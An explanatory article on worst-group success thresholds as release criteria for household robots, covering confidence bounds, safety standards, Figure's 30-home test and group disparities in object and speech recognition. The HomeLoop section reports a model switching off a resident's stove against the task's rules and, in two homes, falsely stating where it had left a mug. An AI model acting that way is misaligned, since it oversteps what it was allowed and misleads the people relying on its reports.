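# Worst-group reliability thresholds as release criteria for household robots

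## What a release threshold is, and what it can be set on

A release threshold is a result that a robot must reach in testing before its maker sells it or switches it on for customers. For a household robot, meaning a machine that folds laundry, clears a kitchen or tidies a bedroom on its own, the natural threshold is a success rate, such as completing 90% of test runs. The maker can apply the threshold to all the runs together, or it can calculate a separate rate for each region, type of home or kind of user and require the lowest rate to meet the threshold. A robot that reaches 90% overall can still fall short of 90% for one of these groups.

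One reason to start from 90% is commercial. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimated that a general-purpose robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. Roboticists they interviewed said warehouse robots already do better than 99%, but a company can arrange a warehouse around its robots, while a home keeps changing. Of the six household chores in the review, laundry folding and bedroom tidying were closest to real-world use as of February 2026.

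### Who decides, and about what

The manufacturer mostly decides how a household robot is tested before release. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a guide to test methods for personal care robots, which leaves the choice of tests and test settings to the manufacturer, based on an assessment of the robot's risks. The manufacturer can also use that assessment to justify tests that are not in the guide. ISO's standards are voluntary, though customers and regulators can insist on certification, as Carole Franklin of the US automation trade association A3 pointed out in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

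Besides picking a percentage, the maker chooses which chores to test and what counts as completing them. It also writes down the operational design domain, which is the places, homes, tasks and other conditions in which the robot is meant to work. Then it runs the tests and compares the results with the threshold. If the robot falls short, the maker decides whether to delay the release, repair the robot, or make a restricted release, only to the groups or places where the robot has met the threshold.

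The operational design domain deserves suspicion, because a maker can raise a robot's success rate without improving the robot, simply by excluding stairs, pets or cramped kitchens. Such restrictions are accepted in factories. For homes, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that children, visitors, clutter and tight spaces are the normal conditions, and that a robot safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults is hardly a domestic robot. That seems right for a product meant for everybody, though a narrow domain is still honest if buyers learn of it before paying.

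When the threshold is set also matters, because a maker that has already seen the results can always choose one that its robot passes. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure, tried between 2023 and 2025 on two cleaning robots, one in a park and one in a pedestrian underpass, and on an assistance robot in a public library. The teams deploying the robots proposed measures, and a panel of experts in robotics, human-robot interaction, safety and economics consolidated them and set the pass and fail criteria before testing. The panel found that the procedure for choosing measures transferred well from one use to another, although identical measures transferred poorly. The robots were tested in public places rather than homes, but a maker of household robots could use the same procedure.

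### Unfinished chores and harmful acts

A release threshold should count task failures, such as leaving half the towels in the basket, separately from safety failures, such as knocking over a toddler. Memmesheimer and colleagues score task fulfilment and safety separately and make safety mandatory, so a robot cannot make up for a safety failure by doing its task well.

Thresholds for task success and safety also differ in scale. A laundry robot that succeeds 95 times in 100 may be a good purchase, but one that avoided hurting anyone in only 95 runs out of 100 would injure somebody about every three weeks if it did one chore a day. Test runs in homes can measure unfinished chores fairly well, but they are poorly suited to measuring harms that should happen only once in many thousands of hours. Safety engineers therefore assess individual safety functions, such as the chain from a sensor that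 detects a person to the brake that stops the arm. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that engineers grade such a function by how often it fails dangerously, using criteria that include how severe an injury would be, how long people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A review of the design documents or source code comes first, followed by experiments on the machine.

The two kinds of failure are not always easy to separate. Water that misses the flowerpot is a nuisance if it lands on tiles but a hazard if it lands on a power strip. Reducing one kind of failure can also increase the other. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure will do less damage but leave more chores unfinished, so a maker that tracks only the completion rate has a reason to let the robot continue when it is unsure. A completion threshold therefore makes sense only for a robot that has already met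 the safety criteria. The arithmetic below covers completed chores, though one can sort harmful acts by group in the same way.

### Average and worst-group success

A group is a set of homes or users that the testers define before testing, for example by region, type of home, age or accent. Suppose a maker sorts its customers' homes into four groups and divides its test runs among the groups in proportion to the number of homes in each.

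| Group | Share of homes | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 98% | 68.6 points |
| B | 15% | 95% | 14.25 points |
| C | 10% | 85% | 8.5 points |
| D | 5% | 70% | 3.5 points |
| All homes | 100% | | 94.85 points |

The average success rate is the share of all test runs, pooled across groups, in which the robot completes the task, here 94.9%. The worst-group success rate is the lowest success rate of any group, here 70% in group D. With a 90% threshold on the average, this robot passes by almost five points. If the same threshold applies to each group, the robot fails in groups C and D.

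Groups C and D hold 15% of the homes and account for 58% of the failures, but the average barely reflects this. If the robot failed every run in group D, the average would still be 91.4%, and the robot would still pass. Raising group A's success rate from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 points to the average, as much as raising group D's from 70% to 84%, so a team with a deadline and a threshold on the average will work on group A.

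An average also depends on where the testing happens. If 90 of every 100 runs are in group A and the other ten are in group B, the same robot scores 97.7%. The true rate in group D does not depend on the mix of homes in the test, although a tester who never visits group D will not discover it.

There is still a good case for using the average. It is the right figure for estimating how many chores the robot will complete across all customers and how many complaints the maker should expect. A 90% threshold in every group, strictly applied to one worldwide release, would also keep the robot out of the 85% of homes where it succeeds at least 95% of the time, in order to protect the other 15%, where it succeeds less often. Whether that is justified depends largely on what else the maker can do for groups C and D, such as selling to A and B first or training the robot with group distributionally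 robust optimization, which minimises the loss of the worst group.

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting test results separately for each group as well as in total. It does not set a threshold, but a worst-group threshold cannot be set without it. One published example separates results by type of garment rather than by home. According to Rivière and Denain, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reports 95% success in folding t-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A household whose laundry is split evenly between the two would see about 85% success, and one that washes mostly jeans would see a lower rate.

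### Floors and gaps

A threshold based on group results can take two forms. A floor criterion requires every group to reach a stated level, such as 90%. A gap criterion limits how much results may differ between groups, for example to five percentage points.

A robot that scores 99, 97, 95 and 91% in the four groups meets the floor but fails the gap criterion, because its best and worst groups differ by eight points. A robot that scores 83, 82, 81 and 80% meets the gap criterion but falls below the floor in every group. Yet customers in every group would be better off with the first robot. The main weakness of a gap criterion on its own is that it can favour a robot that is worse for everybody, and a developer can satisfy it by letting performance in the best group fall.

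A gap criterion is useful when the floor is low. With a floor of 70%, the robot in the table passes, even though it fails customers in group D fifteen times as often as customers in group A who paid the same price. A gap criterion would reject the robot. A maker could also apply both rules, using the floor to guarantee a usable product and the gap to limit how unevenly it serves buyers.

### How sure a tester can be

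All these percentages come from a limited number of runs, so a robot can score well by luck. A robot whose true success rate is exactly 90% has a 12% chance of completing 20 runs in a row (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), so 20 perfect runs are weak evidence that the true rate is above 90%. With 29 runs, the chance of a perfect score falls to just under 5%, and a tester who accepts a 5% risk of being misled by luck can conclude from a perfect score that the true rate is above 90%.

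A lower confidence bound is a success rate that the true rate probably exceeds, given the number of test runs. For 29 successes in 29 runs, the lower bound at 95% confidence is 90.2%. For 27 successes in 30 runs, an observed rate of 90%, it is only about 76%. A threshold is therefore much harder to meet when it is set on the bound instead of the observed rate, especially when there are few runs.

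This affects small groups most. If a maker spreads 200 runs in proportion to the homes in the table, group D gets ten of them. Even ten successes would give a lower bound of only 74%, so no result under this plan could show that the robot reaches 90% in group D. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, so it overstates the evidence when several runs take place in the same kitchen. Ten runs in one kitchen are weaker evidence about a group than one run in each of ten kitchens.

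### Three ways to divide the same customers

So far the groups have been letters. In practice somebody has to draw them, and the same customers divide in at least three ways.

Region matters because appliances, household objects and languages vary by place. Type of home matters because homes differ in stairs, narrow passages, clutter and the distance from the washing machine to the wardrobe. Dividing by user group, for instance by age, accent or way of moving, captures differences in how people speak to the robot and behave around it. An 80-year-old in a small flat in Naples belongs to one group under each division, and the robot may do well for southern Italy, adequately in small flats and badly for people over 75.

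Results are harder to break down by user group than by location or floor plan, because a single home often has several inhabitants. A tester who wants results by age or accent has to record who gave the instruction, or who was in the room, on each run. Lee writes in IEEE Spectrum that the robot changes what people do, and people change what the robot perceives and does next. Success with a given user therefore depends partly on how that user and the robot affect each other.

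Combining divisions also multiplies the number of groups. Five regions, four types of home and four user groups make 13 groups if testers take each division separately, and 80 if they cross all three. Supporting a 90% floor takes at least 29 runs per group, all successful, so few makers will test all 80. They will have to choose which combinations to test, and they will miss any weakness found only in the others.

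### What the safety rules require

The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482. The first edition, ISO (2014), covers personal care robots but excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h. According to BSI, the British standards body, it contains requirements to eliminate the robots' risks or reduce them "to an acceptable level". A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace it and also cover commercial service robots. In June 2026 ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained the published standard.

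The 2024 draft of the new edition, which ISO circulated for comment, addresses hazards individually, including batteries, loss of balance, collisions, autonomous decisions and navigation. For most hazards, it has headings for safe design, protective measures, information for the user and verification. An annex gives performance requirements for safety functions. None of the headings concerns completing chores or reporting separate results for groups of homes or users. The standard deals with harmful acts, so a robot that never completes a chore could in principle comply with it.

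Related industrial standards contain something close to a worst-group rule, but it applies to clothing. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe the objects that stand in for people in tests of certain optical sensors. These are cylinders and cones in white material, reflective material, and a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like corduroy trousers. A sensor has to detect both the black cylinder and the white one, so good average detection across types of clothing is not enough. But these standards mostly assume a healthy working adult who has been instructed about the risks. That assumption excludes children and frail older people, who may not recognise a hazard or be able to dodge it.

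Lee similarly argues that the revised ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but lacks binding criteria and test methods for the dangers that arise between a robot and a person. The standard also leaves unsettled whose gait and habits count as normal, which would have to be decided before setting a floor for each user group. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, but Lee finds them poorly represented in the groups that write the standard.

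Safety standards have a further gap for two-legged robots. ISO is developing *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* for machines that topple when the power fails, but it covers only industrial settings, and ZDNet Korea reports a target publication date of May 2028.

The binding text in the European Union is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive on that date, as a Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms. Manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements before they place a machine on the market. An outside body must assess conformity for six higher-risk categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour while performing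 a safety function. It could include software that detects a person in the path of the arm, but not software that only decides how to fold a sleeve.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 takes machinery out of the technical obligations for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Neither EUROGIP nor the Parliament's summary mentions a success rate for chores, on average or by group. Unless the Commission adds one, a maker that wants a minimum success rate for its worst group will have to choose the rate and the groups itself.

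## Figure's test of one robot in 30 unfamiliar homes

Most of the evidence about robots in ordinary homes also comes from their makers. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published an unusually well-documented test. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), wrote on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and run its robot in them without new training. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It completed 237 of 420 runs, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026).

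Figure disclosed less when it showed a robot running its previous model, Helix 02, unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts.

### How Figure ran the test

The robot is Figure 03, a humanoid 173 cm tall, controlled by an AI model called Helix 2.5. Figure pretrained the model on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It then trained this base model further on each chore, using data from places other than the test homes.

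Figure calls the robot's performance zero-shot, meaning that it was tested in conditions absent from its training. Only the homes and the objects were new, however. Figure had already trained the robot to do all three chores elsewhere, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

The news site Infobae describes the test's rules in the most detail. Before the experiments, Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding for the test. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the chore-specific training data. The robot worked on whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home already had. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the robot's model in all 30 homes, chosen without using test results. It also wrote the scoring rules in advance.

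| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Every towel folded, its four corners within about an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

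Runs earned no partial credit, and a run counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety reasons. This scoring is demanding. A robot that puts each toy away correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, will clear a room of 14 toys in only 56% of runs (0.96¹⁴). The time limits are more lenient. They allow 12 minutes for four towels, and the robot took a little over five in Figure's published video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

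Figure designed the test mainly to see whether pretraining on Index helps, so it also trained a second set of models that started from random values instead of the pretrained model. These models used the same chore data, architecture and settings. Graders scored the runs without knowing which model had controlled the robot. The version without pretraining succeeded in 9% of runs by most accounts, though Леви reports 8.3% in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* and Fox (2026) reports 8% in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. By any of these numbers, pretraining raised the success rate at least sixfold.

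Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with an older model, Helix 02, that had trained in the same place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate on the same chore with half as much chore-specific data. This suggests that unfamiliar homes lowered the new model's success rate only a little on average. But the two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the one with and without pretraining.

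### What an average of 56% leaves open

An average over all runs is useful for comparing two models tested in the same homes on the same chores, but much less useful for working out which households the robot would suit.

The robot's average success rate of 56% is far below a 90% threshold, and the lower confidence bound would be about 52% even if every run were independent. Figure says that it has not solved general humanoid robotics. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* judges 56% too low for everyday chores, though it adds that the rival company 1X is already taking orders for a home robot that remote operators can assist. The average is enough to decide that Helix 2.5 should wait, without a worst-group criterion. The more interesting question is whether a test of the same design, run on a better robot, would reveal a group of homes in which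 it fails.

Neither Infobae nor 腾讯科技 reports a success rate for any single chore or home, so the published figures would not reveal a chore the robot usually fails. Suppose Figure divided its runs evenly, 140 to each chore. The robot could have succeeded in 130 runs with towels (93%), 90 in living rooms (64%) and 17 with beds (12%), and the total would still be 237. These rates are invented, but a robot with them would be a very different product from one that succeeds 56% of the time at every chore. A maker that knew the rate for each chore could release the towel folding and hold back the bed making, but the average alone would give it no reason to treat the chores differently.

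The 183 failed runs also include different kinds of failure. One may have ended with a towel folded an inch and a half out of line, and another with an employee stopping the robot before it hurt someone. Counting safety interventions as failures is stricter than leaving them out, because it removes the incentive to rescue a run and then count it as a success. But a separate count of interventions would be more informative, because a buyer with a small child would want to know whether people intervened twice or 90 times.

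Adcock and Figure's head of AI, Corey Lynch, said in the launch video that the robot recorded a success in each of the 30 homes, according to 爱范儿. This is weak evidence about the worst home. If Figure spread the runs evenly, each home had 14. A robot with a true success rate of only 20% in a home would still have about a 96% chance of at least one success there, because the chance of 14 failures in a row is 0.8^14, or about 4%. With a true rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success is still 77%.

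The published total and the statement about every home also allow for very uneven results. As many as 14 homes could have had one success each, while 15 had a perfect score and one had 13 successes out of 14, for a total of 237. Such a split is very unlikely, but it would mean the robot was nearly ready for about half of the homes and almost useless in the rest.

### Why the worst of 30 homes looks worse than it is

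Publishing a success rate for each of the 30 homes would help, but the lowest rate would not settle the matter. When each rate is based on only a few runs, the lowest is almost always below that home's true rate.

If the robot's true success rate were 56.4% (237 of 420 runs) in every home and its runs were independent, it would succeed in about eight of the 14 runs per home on average. The chance of four or fewer successes in a particular home would be only 3.4%. The chance that all 30 homes would avoid such a low score is 0.966^30, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one home would score four or fewer is about 64%.

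| Successes in 14 runs | Chance in one particular home | Chance in at least one of 30 identical homes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 9.8% | 96% |
| 4 or fewer | 3.4% | 64% |
| 3 or fewer | 0.9% | 23% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.15% | 4.5% |

So one should expect the lowest-scoring home to have four successes, a rate of 29%, even if nothing is wrong there. About nine times out of ten, at least one of the identical homes would also reach 11 or more successes, a rate of at least 79%. A chart of the results would then run from under 30% to nearly 80%, and readers would start looking for reasons, such as the carpet in one home or the good light in another, even though the differences were due to chance.

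A tester can guard against such false alarms by investigating only homes with two or fewer successes. If the robot works equally well in every home, a score that low appears in only about one test in 22. But this rule would catch a home with a true success rate of 20% only 45% of the time. Investigating every home with four or fewer successes would catch a 20% home 87% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in most tests of a robot that works equally well everywhere.

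The better remedy is to return to the lowest-scoring home for 14 new runs and leave out the first 14, because their low score was the reason for choosing that home. An ordinary home will score four or fewer again only 3.4% of the time, while a home with a true success rate of 20% will do so 87% of the time. The tester has to commit to publishing the second result whatever it is. Otherwise a maker can use retests to erase bad scores while keeping lucky ones.

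For the same reason, the groups in a worst-group criterion should usually be larger than a single home. If a tester sorts homes by type before the test and puts, for example, six small flats in one group, that group has 84 runs instead of 14, and luck affects its score much less. Runs in the same home tend to succeed or fail together, so the gain is smaller than it would be with 84 independent runs. Testing several homes also lets the tester distinguish a robot that struggles with small flats in general from one that struggles only with one awkward bedroom. Figure's announcement, as Infobae and 腾讯科技 report it, includes no such groups.

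### One region in the test, many countries in the videos

All 30 homes are in the Bay Area, but the pretraining videos come from a much wider area. When Figure publicly launched its video-collecting app in August 2026, *Introducing Index* reported 264,000 downloads in 108 countries, more than 44,000 people contributing each week and over 16 million uploaded videos. Contributors film themselves cooking, cleaning and doing laundry at home, or working in restaurants, warehouses and factories. Each 1,000 hours of video contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. By October more than 90,000 people were contributing each week, according to Fox.

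Figure's test shows that training on varied video from 108 countries helps a robot in Californian homes, but it doesn't directly show how well the robot would work elsewhere. The robot might do just as well in Osaka or Lagos, or much worse. Figure gives the number of countries but not the hours of video from each, so a few countries could account for most of the collection. To keep the data varied, its staff discard clips that closely resemble ones they have already accepted, and they rebalance the rest using quotas for tasks and clusters of similar videos. Figure mentions no quota for countries or types of home.

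The test conditions also varied less than one might expect from 30 homes. The layouts, beds and sofas belonged to the homes, but Figure brought the toys, towels and bedding. This was sensible in a test of zero-shot performance, because Figure could verify that the objects were new to the robot, though it meant the robot never had to deal with a household's own worn towels or heavy winter duvet. Homes that a company can rent for a robot test are also probably emptier than homes where families live. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a commercial robot would have to cope with.

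This would be a flaw in a release test for a robot sold outside California, though not in Figure's experiment, which was about pretraining. If the maker grouped its customers by region, the 30 Bay Area homes would all fall into one group, and the robot's success rate in every other group would be unknown.

### Partial credit in Physical Intelligence's tests

Physical Intelligence, the company with the 95% success rate for folding t-shirts, tested a robot in new homes 17 months before Figure. In its *π0.5* (2025), wheeled robots with arms put away dishes, made beds and cleared bedroom floors in homes that were not in the training data. The online commentary *Section 6 · what the recipe buys* puts the number of homes at three.

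The company scored these tests differently from Figure, averaging success over the parts of a task, for example by counting the percentage of objects that ended up in the right place. π0.5 scored 94% at moving named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer, but this score is not comparable to Figure's 56%. A robot that handled each toy correctly 94% of the time would put away 14 toys without a mistake in only 42% of runs. A release threshold of 90% therefore means little until the maker states whether it applies to individual objects or to whole chores.

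For a release decision, whole-task scoring seems the safer default, with partial scores alongside it for diagnosis. Many chores are worth little when half done, and a customer who has to check every room for one remaining toy has not been spared much work. But if the robot puts 13 toys in the basket and leaves one under the sofa, the customer has received most of the benefit, and whole-task scoring treats that run like one in which the robot never moved. Partial scores show the difference and help engineers find weaknesses.

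Physical Intelligence also measured how much variety in training matters by training versions of π0.5 on data from different numbers of environments. Performance rose steadily with the number of environments, and after about 100 it came close to that of a version trained in the test homes themselves. When the company left out data from stationary robots it had placed in many other homes, success with the unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 31%.

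This supports Figure's approach of collecting data from as many places as possible. It also suggests that the worst group may be a kind of home that rarely appears in the training data, so a tester could look there first. A test in three homes could confirm this only by luck, and even Figure's 30 might include just one or two homes of that kind.

### What happened when one model moved to ten more homes

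Testing in more homes is much cheaper in simulation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates homes in which a robot works alongside smoke alarms, leak sensors, cameras and residents' smartwatches. An AI model receives an alert or a request and decides what to look at, where to send the robot and whether to intervene. The tasks are difficult mostly because they require judgement. A smoke alarm may go off because a pan is overheating or already on fire, someone is frying dinner, or the sensor is faulty, and each calls for a different response. In the cooking task, switching off the stove counts as a failure.

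The researchers first tested six models on 20 tasks in one house. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 12 tasks in each of two rounds. Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, passed 11 and then 10. Across the six models, 42 of 122 failures involved an action that the task prohibited. None of those 42 failures were Gemma's. It usually failed by doing too little, and in all its tests in the main house it made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made.

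They then moved Gemma to ten more homes. Not every task was possible in every home, so the researchers scored each home-task pair, such as watering the plants in home C. Gemma passed 73 of 174 pairs, or 42.0%. To compare this fairly with the main house, the researchers counted Gemma's main-house result for each task once for every new home where they ran that task. This gave a prediction of 105 passes, or 60.3%. Gemma failed 40 of those 105 pairs and passed 8 that it had been predicted to fail.

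Repeating the tests in the main house would not have revealed the problem. Gemma's results there were stable, with only one of 20 tasks changing outcome between its two rounds. But of the 11 tasks it passed there in the first round, it failed nine in at least one of the new homes.

The kind of mistake also changed. Gemma made prohibited interventions in 15 runs in the new homes, compared with none in the main run. The clearest case was the task with a resident cooking dinner. Gemma left the stove alone both times in the main house but switched it off in seven of the eight new homes where the researchers ran the task. It had also interrupted the cooking in the main house when ElMallah and colleagues showed it the cost of each action, or removed the camera images and left only lists of detected objects. Its restraint evidently depended on details of the original set-up. A maker that had tested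 only in the main house would have described Gemma as a model that sometimes fails to help but does not interfere, which was wrong in the other homes.

Other failures had more ordinary causes. In two homes, the mug that Gemma had to put away was in a dark office, where the object detector could not detect it. In one of these homes, Gemma ran the detector 31 times before switching on the light. In two homes, Gemma left the mug on the dining table but reported that it was on the coffee table.

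Gemma did worst in home E, where it passed 4 of 17 tasks, and best in homes C, G and I, where it passed a little over half. By the same calculation as for Figure's homes, if Gemma's true pass rate were 42% in all ten homes, with 17 equally difficult tasks in each, it would pass four or fewer tasks in at least one home about 63% of the time. The real probability is lower because some tasks are much harder than others, which reduces the variation due to chance. Still, the low score is weak evidence that home E differs from the others. The stove mistake is hard to attribute to chance, because Gemma made it on the same task in seven of eight homes.

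HomeLoop is a limited guide to real robots. It tests decisions but leaves out most of the physical difficulty, because the simulated robot follows computed paths and its object detector uses the simulator's data about the scene. The researchers tested only one model in the new homes, with one run per pair. HomeLoop also covers little of the world's housing. The researchers designed the main house by hand, with a single storey, a garage and a driveway, and based the ten others on the floor plans of real Swiss apartments. The drop from 60.3% to 42.0% is therefore between one invented house and ten Swiss layouts, and it could be larger or smaller in homes elsewhere.

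Even among Swiss apartments, the choice of homes and tasks affected the result. The researchers left out 17 pairs that were possible in principle but that a scripted agent with full access to the simulation's state had not completed. This was reasonable, since they wanted to judge Gemma's decisions and not the layout of the rooms. But a customer in one of those homes would see a robot that could not do the job, and counting the 17 pairs as failures would lower Gemma's success rate to 38%. The researchers had already dropped about 600 of the 3,400 floor plans because they failed an automated check or the software could not furnish them. Some were rejected for problems such as a blocked doorway or a kitchen without a fridge. A robot maker that screened its test homes this way could remove some of the homes where its robot does worst before testing began.

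## Recognising household objects and voices across countries, incomes and speakers

Figure's 30 homes were all in one part of California. Researchers have tested object recognition and speech understanding, two abilities that a household robot depends on, across a much wider range of homes and people. Their photographs and recordings are labelled with details such as income, country, accent or ethnicity, so they can measure performance separately for each group. Through this disaggregated evaluation, they have repeatedly found weaknesses that did not show in the average scores.

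### Soap, spices and toothbrushes in 264 homes

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested how well six image-recognition systems named household items around the world. They used Dollar Street, a set of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. After dropping abstract categories such as "most loved item", they had about 20,000 photographs of 117 kinds of object, including stoves, toothbrushes and washing detergent.

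Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a research model. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and human annotators counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for homes with monthly incomes above $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Accuracy was also roughly 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

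DeVries and colleagues suggest two main reasons. Objects with the same name can look different, and they can appear in different surroundings. For example, all six systems mistook the soap in one Nepalese home for food, including cheese, bread and cake, and a toothbrush is harder to recognise in a home without a bathroom. The researchers trace both problems to the image collections that developers commonly use for training, which contain few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Developers built most of these collections by searching the web in English, and a search for "spices" in Hindi returns quite different pictures.

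Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street labels some photographs by what the object is for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool. A system that answers "pot" names the object correctly but is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes new labels that separate an object's name from its function. A straw mat labelled "bed" now has its ordinary name as well as the description "object used for sleeping". A household robot would need both, because someone may ask it to pick up the mat or to make the bed.

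### Better models, but still an income gap

Later researchers usually sort the Dollar Street homes into three income levels and four regions, as *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) describes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the percentage of correct answers by income level and region for the image model of that name and two earlier models.

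| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Accuracy rose in every group from SEERv2 to DINOv3, and the gap between low- and high-income homes shrank from 26.9 to 21.3 percentage points. But the error rate in low-income homes went from 3.0 to 3.3 times the rate in high-income homes, because errors fell by a quarter in low-income homes and by a third in high-income ones.

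Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, show less progress. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of these models that developers can use as the vision component of larger AI systems. The best version named 57.2% of Dollar Street objects correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28.3 points between income levels. The new models narrowed this gap by at most 1.6 points compared with the original SigLIP models of the same size and image resolution.

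Training on much more data hardly helped either. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on one, ten and a hundred billion image-text pairs. With each increase in data, their largest model's income gap on Dollar Street went from 32.2 to 33.0 to 32.1 points. They conclude that the extra data reduces disparities, but on this dataset only the smallest model's gap shrank at both steps, from 32.5 to 29.9 to 29.0 points, while the middle-sized model's gap grew slightly. They also found that filtering the data for quality, which usually raises scores on standard tests, lowered scores on culturally diverse ones.

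The most recent paper, *STAMP* (2026), presents a way to predict which models will cope with unfamiliar data. On Dollar Street, the models it favours gain more accuracy in high-income homes than in low-income ones, which is consistent with the earlier results. The income gap has therefore not closed, but it is harder to say whether it has grown or shrunk since 2019, because DeVries and colleagues allowed five guesses and used human judges, while the later tests score answers differently.

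A developer could still report a much better result by using another test set. *GeoDE* (2023) introduced a set of object photographs from six world regions. It covers objects chosen because they vary in appearance between regions, but it excludes wild animals not found everywhere and merges variants such as temples, churches and mosques into one class. Wang and colleagues' largest model, trained on all hundred billion pairs, scored 95.2% on GeoDE, with a gap of 2.7 points between regions. The same model scored 52.6% on Dollar Street, so a buyer who saw only the GeoDE result would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

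### How the choice of groups changes the result

Whether DINOv3 meets a release criterion can also depend on how the tester groups the homes. Suppose a robot maker required at least 75% accuracy in every group. The model would pass if the maker grouped the photographs by region, where the lowest score is 76.7% (Africa), but fail if it grouped them by income, where the lowest is 69.6% (low-income homes). A 15-point limit on the gap between groups would produce the same results, since the largest gap is 14.0 points between regions and 21.3 between income levels.

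This happens because each region contains a mixture of rich and poor homes. If region made no difference, and two thirds of the African photographs came from low-income homes and the rest from high-income ones, the African average would be 76.7%, exactly the figure DINOv3 achieved. The real mixture is surely different, and region probably does matter. But DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy rose with income even within the 2,221 photographs from India.

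Grouping homes by region would lead a maker to different remedies than grouping them by income. If the maker collected more images in Africa in response to the regional result, it might photograph well-equipped flats in Nairobi and do little for poor households in either Africa or Asia. If it kept the robot out of Africa, it would turn away some customers whose homes the robot could handle, while still selling to low-income homes elsewhere.

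Hardly any low-income households will probably buy a $20,000 robot, so a maker could reasonably draw the income bands around likely customers. For a robot this expensive, the 5.2-point difference between medium and high incomes may matter more than the larger gap between low and medium incomes. But the maker should set the bands, like the threshold, before it sees any results.

### Speech recognition since 2020

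The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). The gap remained when both groups spoke identical phrases. This suggested that it came from the systems' acoustic models, which process the sounds of speech, rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar.

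A comparison of two groups can miss a third that fares worse. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 tests of four commercial speech recognition systems with speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. IBM's system had an error rate of 21% for both African American and white speakers, so a test of only those two groups would have found no gap, but its error rate for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers was 35%. Google's system had its highest error rate, 26%, for African American speakers. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could have changed the ranking.

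In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer speech recognition models that anyone can download. All nine had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a common test with no information about speaker groups. On Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,500 recordings of US speakers reading the same sentences, every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers, and the difference from white speakers was statistically significant for eight of the nine.

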